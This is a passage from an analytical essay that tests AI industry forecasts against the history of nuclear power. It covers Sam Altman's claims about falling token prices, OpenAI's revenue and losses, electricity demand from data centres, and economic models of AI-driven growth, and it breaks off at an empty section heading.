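In July 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, revived Strauss's phrase when he told a banking conference at the Federal Reserve that his company was about to deliver "intelligence too cheap to meter". He added that OpenAI had cut the cost of each unit of intelligence more than tenfold in each of the previous five years (Lichtenberg, 2025, *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’ is AI’s next frontier, Sam Altman says*). Unlike Strauss, who expressed a personal hope and gave no price, Altman was speaking for a company that sells the product, and he gave a rate that outsiders can check against public price lists.

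According to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*, Altman told an infrastructure conference in March 2026 that people would buy intelligence "from us on a meter". He still wanted to make it too cheap to meter, though he conceded that the phrase "didn't quite work" for energy. AI companies sell consumers flat monthly subscriptions, much as New York once charged for water by the number of taps, but businesses that build on the models mostly pay by the token.

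In a June 2025 essay quoted in Beebom's *Sam Altman Reveals ChatGPT’s Energy Bill and the Road to Superintelligence*, Altman also wrote that the cost of intelligence should "eventually converge to near the cost of electricity". He said an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a thousand such queries costs about 3.4 cents.

The Cleveland utility's objection to Strauss applies here too, because electricity is a small part of the cost of running a model. Suppose an AI chip costs $30,000, lasts five years and draws one kilowatt all year, including its cooling. If investors want a 10% return, the chip costs about $7,900 a year and its electricity about $880. The price of AI could then approach the cost of electricity only if chips became almost free.

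### Does the price fall tenfold a year?

Altman wrote in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations* that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. As evidence, he cited a roughly 150-fold drop in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024.

According to the research group Epoch AI, a million tokens cost $37.50 with GPT-4 and $7.50 with GPT-4o, a fivefold drop. The 150-fold figure fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that cost $0.26. GPT-4o mini beat GPT-4 on some mathematics tests but scored lower on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge. A 150-fold drop in 16 months also doesn't fit Altman's rule, since it equals about 40-fold a year.

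The data support the rule better than the example. The cheapest model to match GPT-4's MMLU score by May 2024 cost $2.19, a 17-fold drop in 14 months, or about elevenfold a year. For the older and weaker GPT-3, the price of matching its score fell from $60 in late 2021 to $0.07 in October 2024, also about tenfold a year. But Altman's July 2025 version of the rule, a drop of more than tenfold in each of five years, implies a total drop of over 100,000-fold. GPT-3 cost $60 in 2020, so an equally capable model would have had to cost less than a tenth of a cent by 2025. The lowest price in Epoch AI's data is about a hundred times that.

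Other researchers get different rates, mainly because they hold different things constant. Epoch AI looked for the cheapest model that reached a given score on one of six benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied each model's token price by the number of tokens it used on the whole test. The number of tokens matters because newer "reasoning" models write long working notes before they answer, and customers pay for those tokens too.

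*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracks what customers bought on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between models by changing one line of code. It uses regression to estimate how the price per token would have changed if capability, speed and other features had stayed the same. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) follows price tiers, and *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) simply compares OpenAI's posted prices for input text.

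| Series | Years | What stays constant | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2021–25 | Score on a benchmark | 9-fold to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2024–25 | Score, counting all tokens used | 5-fold to 10-fold |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2024–26 | Capability, speed and other features | 3.4-fold |
| Du, cheapest tier | 2020–26 | Price tier | 1.9-fold |
| Du, middle tier | 2020–26 | Price tier | 1.6-fold |
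| *From BERT to Frontier Agents* | 2020–26 | Nothing | 2-fold |
| Zhang and colleagues, average price paid | 2024–26 | Nothing | 1.2-fold |

The range within a single study can be just as wide. For a set of hard science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell 1.7-fold. They had too little data on programming tasks to be sure that prices fell at all. Their main estimate covers only models that were the best value when they were released. Among all models, prices fell about half as fast.

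Epoch AI has since revised its view. Its *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) calls the earlier series less than ideal evidence, because the series ignored reasoning models and developers may have tuned models to the tests. The paper estimates that prices fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In September, David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI put the fall at 13-fold a year.

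Altman's tenfold fall in price is therefore a fair summary for a customer who always switches to the cheapest model that meets a fixed standard of work, as measured by benchmarks. A customer who stays with one model gets almost none of the fall, because nearly all of it came from new models. On OpenRouter, sellers rarely changed a model's price after launch, and the prices of existing models, weighted by use, rose by about 11% a year.

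Benchmarks probably also overstate the abilities of cheap new models. In July 2026 OpenAI began selling GPT-5.6 Luna at a fifth of the token price of GPT-5.5, the flagship model it had released eleven weeks earlier. Luna did better on 9 of the 23 benchmarks that OpenAI reported for both models. But on a test of finding details in very long documents, it scored 41%, against 82% for GPT-5.5. A law firm that chose Luna for its average score might find that it misses details GPT-5.5 would have caught.

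None of this shows that the trend will continue. Epoch AI's researcher expects that models below a certain size may not work well as general agents, however well they are trained. The consulting firm Gartner (2026) predicts that the cost of running a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) will fall by more than 90% between 2025 and 2030. A 90% fall over five years means that the cost falls only about 1.6-fold a year. This is consistent with the faster estimates, because Gartner holds the size of the model fixed, while much of the past saving came from making smaller models as good as larger ones. If developers can no longer save money that way, costs would fall at a rate closer to Gartner's.

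### Cheaper tokens, larger bills

Customers pay for tokens, and the amount they spend depends on three quantities:

bill = number of tasks × tokens per task × price per token

Altman predicts only a version of the third, and he also wrote that lower prices lead to much more use. If prices fall tenfold and customers buy 20 times as many tokens, their bills double. OpenAI needs something like this to happen, because tenfold price cuts without a matching increase in use would soon leave it with very little revenue.

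Tokens per task have risen sharply for customers who use agents, models that plan and carry out a job in many steps. Gartner estimates that an agent uses 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot. If the price per token falls 3.4-fold while a customer switches to an agent that uses 15 times as many tokens, each task costs more than four times as much as before.

Newer models can also need fewer tokens to reach the same performance. One OpenAI model needed 43 million tokens in April 2025 to answer about 27% of the problems in a hard mathematics test correctly, and a newer one needed 5 million that December. OpenAI charged more per token for the newer model, so the cost fell about threefold rather than ninefold.

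But few customers keep using models at the old level of capability. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark on new models had stayed flat or risen since 2024, and a single programming benchmark now costs thousands of dollars for some models. On OpenRouter, the price of a given capability fell by 71% a year, but the average price paid fell by only 17%, so buyers got most of the improvement as better models rather than lower prices. OpenRouter's weekly volume grew from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. That growth may not be unusual, since Zhang and colleagues found that it was no faster than the growth in tokens Google reports processing across all its products.

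The price of OpenAI's flagship model has not fallen. GPT-5.5 costs $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. With three input tokens for each output token, the average is $11.25 per million tokens, compared with $7.50 for GPT-4o two years earlier.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 230 working days that is about $550,000 a year, probably comparable to what many companies pay a senior engineer. These researchers are an extreme case, because they don't pay the bill and their employer's cost is presumably below the list price. Still, no seller could offer that much use for a flat fee to anyone who asked. Altman had told the Federal Reserve conference about a coding job that once took an expert days, which AI finished for less than a dollar. Both figures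 can be accurate, because people request much more work when they can get a day's worth for a dollar.

### Do prices cover costs?

A falling price is good evidence of falling costs only if the seller isn't covering part of the cost itself, as General Electric and Westinghouse did with their turnkey reactors. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. On that measure, its costs were about $20.9 billion. Customers paid 48% of that, compared with the 54% of costs paid by buyers of the 13 turnkey reactors.

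The resemblance is weaker than it looks, because an AI company has two very different kinds of cost:

profit = tokens sold × (price per token − cost of running the model per token) − cost of developing models

The turnkey losses were all on the plants, but OpenAI's total also includes research and training for models it has not yet sold. The two published totals therefore don't show whether customers paid more than it cost to run the models they used. They did if research, training and other costs unrelated to serving customers came to more than $10.9 billion in the quarter. If those costs were lower, OpenAI was selling tokens at a loss.

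According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, so here too the bill for them does not show how much went to each use.

Prices for open-weight models are better evidence of what it costs to run a model. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so any company with suitable chips can run the model and sell access to it. Hosts that did not pay for the development compete mostly on price, and Gundlach and colleagues argue that they can charge little more than their running costs. They found that prices for open-weight models had fallen almost as fast as prices for closed ones. After they removed the effect of cheaper chips, a threefold yearly improvement remained, which they attribute to better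 algorithms. Hosts with generous investors can also sell below cost, but dozens of them are unlikely to do so by steadily increasing amounts. Most of the fall in price therefore probably comes from a fall in the cost of running models.

The companies also cannot treat the cost of development as a one-off. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model on OpenRouter loses half of its share of revenue within twelve weeks and 96% within a year, mostly to newer models from rivals. Its developer has perhaps a year to recover the cost of building it before having to pay for another, while a reactor's owner has 40 years or more.

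So far, market growth has made up for much of the revenue that models lose as their market share falls. Total revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold in a typical leading model's first year, so a model with a tiny share of the market at the end of the year earned only 8% less than at the start. The largest developers' revenue has grown more slowly, and at their rate the same loss of share would have cut a model's revenue by 67% to 78%. A company that spends on new models as if sales will keep multiplying is in a similar position to a utility that ordered reactors because electricity demand had always doubled every ten years.

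The economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Altman in October 2025 for Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. Cowen argued that making the smartest model has a large fixed cost, but cheaper rivals can do routine jobs, such as booking a hotel, and so limit what OpenAI can charge for them. Altman agreed that margins would fall. He expected OpenAI to earn its money from things that only the smartest model could do, such as new science, and said the routine jobs were still worth doing.

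Some investors also think the chips will wear out or become outdated sooner than the five or six years over which their owners spread the cost. If the $30,000 chip in the earlier example lasts only three years, repaying it takes $12,100 a year instead of $7,900. Like the interest rate assumed for a reactor, the assumed life of a chip can turn a profit into a loss even if the product stays the same.

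### Forecasts of revenue

Revenue forecasts are easier to check than claims about intelligence, and some have been good. In September 2024 the *New York Times* reported, from documents OpenAI had shown investors, that the company expected revenue of $11.6 billion in 2025. This was more than triple the previous year's sales, but still slightly too low, because OpenAI took in about $13 billion. Forecasts of nuclear power's growth were hardly ever too low after 1962. In the same documents, OpenAI forecast revenue of $100 billion in 2029, which nobody can check yet.

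The record for 2026 is worse. News reports in September put OpenAI's annualized revenue, usually the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, at $70 billion. On 8 October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion. The same day, a source told Reuters that OpenAI had given investors a September figure of almost $50 billion, less than it had earlier signalled, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*.

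Mills reports that, according to sources, the higher figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, so OpenAI had not lost $20 billion of sales. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use an OpenAI model and the cloud company passes on $30, OpenAI's revenue is $100 when counted in full but $30 when counted by what OpenAI receives. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap*, calls the correction a matter of method and not a collapse.

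A difference in method can still mislead people. A reader who compared an older OpenAI figure, calculated by the method that gives lower totals, with the $70 billion would have seen growth that had not happened. Comparing OpenAI's $50 billion with Anthropic's revenue would now make OpenAI look too small. The reported costs of American reactors could mislead in the same way, because state regulators allowed different ways of counting interest.

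The more serious miss came afterwards. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualized revenue had not grown in two months and that the company's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its internal projections. Two months is a short record, and OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Its third-quarter revenue had almost tripled in a year. But an error of nearly 20% is large for a forecast made only months ahead. In 1972, American utilities overestimated the power stations they would build in the second half of the decade by 25%, and they were forecasting up to eight years ahead.

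OpenAI has kept raising its forecasts of how much cash it will use up. In September 2025 The Information reported that the company expected to use up $115 billion through 2029, about $80 billion more than it had projected earlier. By October 2026 the forecast was about $278 billion for 2026 to 2030, according to a *Financial Times* report that Blake summarises. The later forecast runs a year further, but that explains only part of the increase. OpenAI used up $8.5 billion in 2025.

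This looks like the utilities' habit of raising a reactor's estimate after each increase in cost. An important difference is that OpenAI has been choosing to buy more computing and could in principle buy less, whereas a utility that paid three times its forecast got the plant it had planned. OpenAI's investors also bear the losses for now, while utilities could pass many of theirs on to customers. Altman told Cowen that, given the size of the economic effect he expects, the government "ends up as the insurer of last resort", though he did not want it to write the industry's insurance policies.

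### Electricity for data centres

AI companies' plans become electricity forecasts when they ask utilities for power. An earlier forecast of this kind failed badly. In 1999 the American coal industry claimed that information technology would need half the nation's electricity by 2020, and that the country therefore needed many more coal-fired power stations. Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, writes that even top officials believed this and that investors lost money on hundreds of unneeded plants. In 2024 data centres used about 4.5% of American electricity. Adding the computers in homes and offices would not come close to bringing the total to half.

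Amory Lovins, an energy analyst, has argued for efficiency and against nuclear power since the 1970s, so his scepticism about new power stations is no surprise. The coal industry was a promoter and used its forecast to argue for buying coal.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) advises governments, does not sell electricity, and is separate from the atomic agency in Vienna. In November 2026 it projected that the world's data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, about twice the 485 they used in 2025, and that AI facilities would account for three quarters of the increase. That is growth of almost 16% a year. Lovins puts the average power use of the world's data centres in 2023 at 41 gigawatts, or about 360 terawatt-hours over the year, so their use also grew by about 16% a year between 2023 and 2025. The projection in effect extends this trend, although the IEA also considered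 what might slow it, including delays in grid connections and shortages of memory and power equipment.

The IEA's projection has also been fairly stable. In April 2025 it was about 945 terawatt-hours for 2030, and the IEA raised it by 6% over the next 19 months. By contrast, the Atomic Energy Commission nearly doubled its forecast for 1980 between 1964 and 1967. Consultants' forecasts vary more. Lovins cites one from McKinsey in which the load of the world's data centres grows by 441% between 2023 and 2030. Applied to his figure of 41 gigawatts, that growth gives about 220 gigawatts, nearly twice the average power use in the IEA's projection.

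The steady total hides a much less certain calculation:

electricity for AI = amount of AI work × electricity per unit of work

AI's electricity use depends on the amount of computing work and the efficiency with which it is done, and both change very fast. Lovins estimates that efficiency improves roughly fourfold a year. If the amount of work grows fivefold, electricity use rises by 25% a year, and if it grows threefold, electricity use falls by 25%. A forecaster who is slightly wrong about either rate can get the direction of change wrong. The coal industry's forecast was wrong partly because computers became far more efficient as people bought more of them. AI's electricity use has risen so far because the amount of work has grown faster than efficiency.

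Requests to utilities give much higher figures than the IEA's. By February 2025 the operator of the Texas grid had received requests to connect 99 gigawatts of new demand, up from 41 gigawatts a year earlier. The highest demand it had ever served was 85.5 gigawatts. Data centres accounted for 41 gigawatts of the requests, and the rest came from hydrogen plants, cryptocurrency miners and other large users. The operator forecast that peak demand would reach 148 gigawatts by 2030, 73% above the record. In Northern Virginia, data centres had contracts for 40 gigawatts, about eight times what they were using.

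A request commits a developer to far less than a reactor order committed a utility. Someone who wants to build one data centre can apply in several places and build wherever the connection comes first or the terms are best. Thirty-six states subsidise data centres, and Lovins describes technology companies playing suppliers and communities off against each other, which they can do only by negotiating with several at once. Each utility then counts the same project in its own forecast. A rough correction is

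likely demand = capacity requested ÷ applications per project × share of projects built × share of capacity used

If developers file two applications for each project, build half of the projects and use 70% of the capacity they requested, the 41 gigawatts of data-centre requests in Texas would become about 7 gigawatts of actual demand. Those three numbers are guesses, which a utility could replace with real figures by asking developers where else they have applied. Even without duplicates, some projects fail. Gizmodo reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had dropped a planned expansion of its Stargate data centre in Texas because of financing problems. The IEA expects that not all planned projects will go ahead. According to its 2026 outlook, the plans in Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what the local grids can now support.

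Utilities have a reason to believe the larger figures, because they still earn a return on what they build. In Georgia, the utility expected data centres to account for 80% of the growth in its power sales up to 2028. Five technology companies that were future customers challenged that projection in 2024, saying they would need less power than the utility planned to supply. They may have wanted to avoid paying for spare power stations, but they also knew more about their own plans than the utility did.

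The IEA's projection is safer than the nuclear forecasts for 2000 because it covers a shorter period. If data centres' electricity use grows by 10% a year instead of 16%, it will reach about 780 terawatt-hours in 2030 and the projection will be 28% too high, a small error compared with the Atomic Energy Commission's factor of twelve. But a gas-fired power station that a utility builds for a data centre can run for 30 years or more. To recover its cost, the utility has to be right about the customer's demand long after 2030, and it can learn almost nothing about that demand from the number of requests it has today.

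## Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would raise American productivity by less than 1% in total over ten years. In the 2026 blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. At that rate an economy doubles in less than three years, compared with 35 years at 2% growth.

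Both figures follow from fairly standard economics. Acemoglu added up what AI would save on tasks that people already do. To reach 30%, a forecaster must assume that AI will also do research and help build more machines, so that growth causes further growth.

### Acemoglu's estimate and the replies

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, the published version of his 2024 paper, relied on a version of Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten. When a technology makes some tasks cheaper,

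gain in total factor productivity = share of output affected × average cost saving

If AI makes tasks that account for 10% of a country's output 20% cheaper, the country can produce the same output with 2% less labour and equipment. Herbert Simon used the same reasoning to set an upper limit on the gain from atomic power.

Acemoglu took his inputs from research published by early 2024. AI could help with tasks that made up about 20% of output. He expected companies to find it worth the cost for 23% of those tasks within ten years, or 4.6% of output. In two early trials, one of customer support and one of office writing, AI saved an average of 27% of labour costs. Labour was a little over half the cost of the tasks, so the total saving was 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. He thought even this might be too high, because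 the trials tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

The theorem itself does not imply a small result. The first row below is Acemoglu's calculation, and the other rows use illustrative inputs.

| Tasks AI can help with, as a share of output | Share of those where companies use it | Saving in labour cost | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 80% | 27% | 2.3% |
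| 20% | 80% | 80% | 6.8% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 17% |

The 23% came from a study of the cost of automating visual tasks, and it is probably the most outdated input, because AI prices have fallen so far since. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel kept Acemoglu's method but questioned some of his inputs. They estimated 0.7 percentage points a year (cited in Jones and Tonetti, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, 2026), which is about ten times his estimate and close to the figure in the third row.

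*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from Acemoglu's list of four ways AI could affect productivity. His estimate covers only two of them, automating more tasks and helping workers with the tasks they keep. It leaves out new kinds of work and new products, which Hulten's theorem handles badly because a drug that nobody could make before, for example, has no earlier cost from which to calculate a saving.

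### Labour's share and electricity's share

Nuclear power could have added only a little to growth because people spent so little on electricity. AI could in principle do the work people are paid to do, and labour income is about 60% of output in rich countries. The table applies the two formulas from the discussion of Simon's work to both shares, assuming electricity is 3% of output.

| Fall in cost | Electricity, if use stays the same | Electricity, if use grows (Cobb-Douglas) | Labour, if use stays the same | Labour, if use grows (Cobb-Douglas) |
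|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5% | 2.1% | 30% | 52% |
| 90% | 2.7% | 7.2% | 54% | 298% |
| 100% (free) | 3% | no limit | 60% | no limit |

Halving the cost of electricity would have raised national income by about as much as a year of ordinary growth. Halving the cost of everything people do at work would raise it by 30% to 52%, equal to 13 to 21 years of growth at 2%. This gap is the most important economic difference between nuclear power and AI. The small effect that cheap reactors would have had on national income is therefore not evidence against large growth forecasts for AI.

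The ceiling is not a forecast of how much of the gain will arrive, or when. Software alone cannot lay bricks or wash patients, so reaching the full 60% would also take capable and affordable robots. Companies also have to adopt the technology, and adoption is what the nuclear capacity forecasts got wrong.

The choice of formula also matters much more for AI. It made little difference to Simon's conclusion about electricity, but a 90% cut in the cost of labour produces a gain of 54% under one formula and 298% under the other.

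### Bottlenecks

Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes, because it uses each task's share of output before the change. When a task becomes much cheaper, its share grows if people respond by buying far more of it, and further improvements are then worth more. If they buy only a little more, the share shrinks until further improvements hardly matter.

Computing has behaved more like the second case. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive. According to Jones's lecture slides, income from information technology has stayed at roughly 3% to 4.5% of what American businesses produce since the mid-1980s. The fall in the price of computing has offset most of the growth in its use.

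Jones blames "weak links", his name for bottlenecks. Suppose an engineer needs ten hours to inspect a bridge and report on it, nine at a desk and one on the bridge. If AI does the desk work instantly, the engineer can finish ten reports in the time that one used to take. If the AI becomes a thousand times better, the engineer still finishes ten, because each inspection still takes an hour on the bridge. If AI can do only five of the nine hours of desk work, output doubles, however good the AI is at those five.

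For a whole economy, the size of the cap depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0 the recipe is fixed, like four wheels to a car. The Cobb-Douglas formula assumes σ = 1. If AI produces an unlimited amount of the tasks that account for a share s of output, and the quantity of everything else stays the same, then for σ below 1

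new output ÷ old output = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

| Share of output with unlimited supply | Output if σ = 0.2 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 times | 1.02 times |
| 50% | 1.19 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 3.2 times | 100 times |

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so on these assumptions free and unlimited software would make the country at most about 2% richer. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes one of Jones's illustrative calculations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and raises output by 19%. The formula gives the same figure if σ is 0.2, but if σ is 0.5, the same AI would double output. The blogger, who edits the journal that published Jones's essay, takes the 19% as a sign that the effects will be modest for a decade or two. But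 the result depends heavily on σ, which economists have measured only for past technologies.

In the formula, the displaced office workers also stay idle. Some could move to tasks that AI can't do, which would ease the bottleneck and raise output further.

Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that bottlenecks explain much of why AI developers and economists disagree. An engineer who sees a model go from doing 50% of the tasks in a job to doing 90% has seen enormous progress. But if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.2, even an unlimited supply of the automated tasks would raise output by only 19% in the first case and 78% in the second, and most of the possible gain would still depend on the last few tasks.

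### How growth could reach 30% a year

Cheaper work raises output once, but to grow by 30% year after year, an economy has to keep adding something that produces more of itself. Machines can't do that today because every new factory needs workers, and the number of workers grows slowly.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory that they revised in 2025, work out what happens if machines can replace workers entirely. In their simplest case,

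growth in the number of machines = share of output reinvested × machines that one machine can build in a year − share that wear out

If each robot produces another robot's worth of goods a year, owners reinvest 40% of that output, and 10% of robots wear out each year, then the number of robots and their output both grow by 30% a year, even without further invention. If engineers also keep improving the robots, the growth rate rises.

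The payback time matters as much as the automation. If a robot needs three years to produce another robot's worth of goods, the same economy grows by only about 3% a year (0.4 × ⅓ − 0.1), even though nobody has to work. A forecast of 30% growth is therefore partly a forecast of how cheaply and quickly people or machines can build factories, mines and power stations. Robots might build these much faster than people do, but nobody has yet shown that they can, and the reactor forecasts were most wrong about construction costs.

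Land and minerals would slow such an economy less than one might expect. Natural resources account for less than 5% of income, and people use energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. Trammell and Korinek assume that resources keep a 5% share and derive

long-run growth = growth in technology ÷ (1 − share of income going to machines)

If technology improves by 1% a year and machines account for one third of income, the economy grows by 1.5% a year. If machines take over all of labour's share as well, their share rises to 95% and growth rises to 20% a year.

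Automating research has a less certain effect than automating production. Let r be the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1%. Suppose AI does the research, so that more output pays for more computers and more computers do more research. A 1% improvement in technology then leads to a further improvement of r%, which leads to another of r² and so on. The total is

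1 + r + r² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

For the economy as a whole, the usual estimate of r is about one third, because new ideas have become harder to find. At that value, the loop multiplies growth in technology by 1.5. If r is 1 or more, the sum has no limit and growth explodes. Trammell and Korinek report estimates of about 5 for computer chips and more than 1 for software, so an explosion could begin in computing even though the rest of the economy would not support one.

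Growth could also be very fast for a while when r is only a third. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The capacity of the chips has doubled about every ten months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) contrasts this kind of growth with today's growth in total research effort, which is less than 5% a year, and argues that AI could bring a century of technical progress in under ten years.

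The arithmetic supports that claim if one accepts its premise. With r at a third, research effort growing by 5% a year improves technology by about 1.6% a year. Effort that doubles every ten months would improve it by about 32% a year, so a century of progress at the old rate would take about six years. But past increases in research effort included laboratories and test equipment as well as people, and virtual researchers would supply only the thinking. Many experiments also have to be run one after another. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that this could slow even AI research, because a thousand researchers can't finish a sequence of ten experiments a thousand times faster than one can.

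Competition might also slow AI-driven growth. In some growth models, companies pay for research only because an invention earns profits until a better one replaces it. If inventions arrive too quickly, none earns enough to cover the cost of developing it. AI developers already have a mild version of this problem, because newer models quickly take over a leading model's share of revenue.

### Two simulations that disagree

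*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops together. Discoveries in one field help research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the combined loops are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. The paper simulates an economy in which AI does all software research and just 5% of research in other fields, with rates based on recent AI progress. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years. This is impossible in a real economy, so the result means that growth becomes faster than the model can describe.

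Jones and Christopher Tonetti include a similar loop, in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation, but they find much slower growth. In their main simulation, based on American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In a second simulation, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, and growth explodes around 2060. Growth explodes in their model only once machines have taken over the last of the weak links.

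Both papers include bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if task automation advances fast enough, so the papers disagree mainly about how fast it will advance. Jones and Tonetti base their estimate of that speed on history, which is a reasonable place to start but would miss a break from past trends. The blog Bayesian Investor raises essentially this objection. Jones and Tonetti's fastest case has growth of 13% by 2040, and the blog forecasts more than twice that, on the expectation that automation will come sooner.

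Neither set of numbers is very firm. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate which tasks businesses had automated in each year, a measurement they call "heroic". They label the paper preliminary and warn that the numbers may change. They had earlier put the extra output from faster growth at 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060. The three findings on the other side are not independent, because Anton Korinek is an author of the theoretical review, the six-year simulation and the Anthropic Institute's growth scenarios.

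Forecasts of explosive growth are also older than computers. Fisher and Severini recount that the historian Henry Adams extrapolated the doubling of coal output into a general law of acceleration. In 1909 he predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams had no mechanism to explain the acceleration, but today's models specify one, so we can say what would have to be true for them to be right.

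### What forecasters expect, and by when

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports the most thorough survey of such forecasts. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the institute and its partners questioned 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with excellent records in forecasting contests, and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

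AI company employees have an obvious interest in high forecasts, but their median forecast was no higher than that of the economists, who don't share that interest. Promoters of nuclear reactors were less restrained in their forecasts. The AI company employees may have been cautious, or they may have stayed close to the usual figure because they lacked confidence in a subject outside their field.

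The groups differed more when the survey asked them to assume rapid progress. In that scenario, by 2030 AI runs companies as well as a competent chief executive and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Economists gave it a 14% chance. Their median forecast if it happened was growth of 3.3% in 2030 and 3.5% in 2050. The AI experts' medians were 3.7% and 5.3%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. The economists' 80% range for 2050 ran from 1% to 7%.

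These forecasts are surprisingly low for machines that can do almost everything. Wladawsky-Berger reports that the economists expected total factor productivity to grow by 2% in 2030 and 2.5% in 2050 in the rapid scenario, up from 1%. This AI would not count as transformative under the threshold that Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal proposed, which requires growth of at least three times the historical average.

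At 3.5% a year the economy would be 25% larger in 2050 than at 2.5%. If σ is 0.2, the bottleneck formula gives about the same gain, 26%, for an unlimited supply of everything that people now do at work. The economists were in effect assuming very strong bottlenecks, very slow adoption or large losses elsewhere. Their written reasons included all of these: earlier technologies took decades to raise productivity, power stations and robot factories take years to build, populations are ageing, and wars or unrest could reduce output. Some also pointed out that no rich country has sustained growth of 10% or more, but no rich country has had the machines that the scenario assumes.

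*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), from a small research group called the AI Futures Project, predicted that the effect of superhuman AI over the following decade would exceed that of the industrial revolution. Its dates, however, are for what AI can do inside an AI company. An "automated coder" is AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. A "superhuman AI researcher" is AI that a company would prefer, working alone, to the world's best human researchers working without AI. Either could arrive without visibly changing national output that year.

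The AI Futures Project's dates have moved a good deal. *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the most likely year, but its authors' median dates were somewhat later. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed their forecasts little in August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now expected the superhuman researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

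The group does not sell AI, and it has argued for regulating the companies that do. But its reputation rests heavily on *AI 2027*, so it has reason to welcome evidence that the scenario is on schedule. To its credit, it also publishes unfavorable results. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. Few nuclear forecasters ever published a similar comparison of their predictions with what happened.

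### Measured effects up to late 2026

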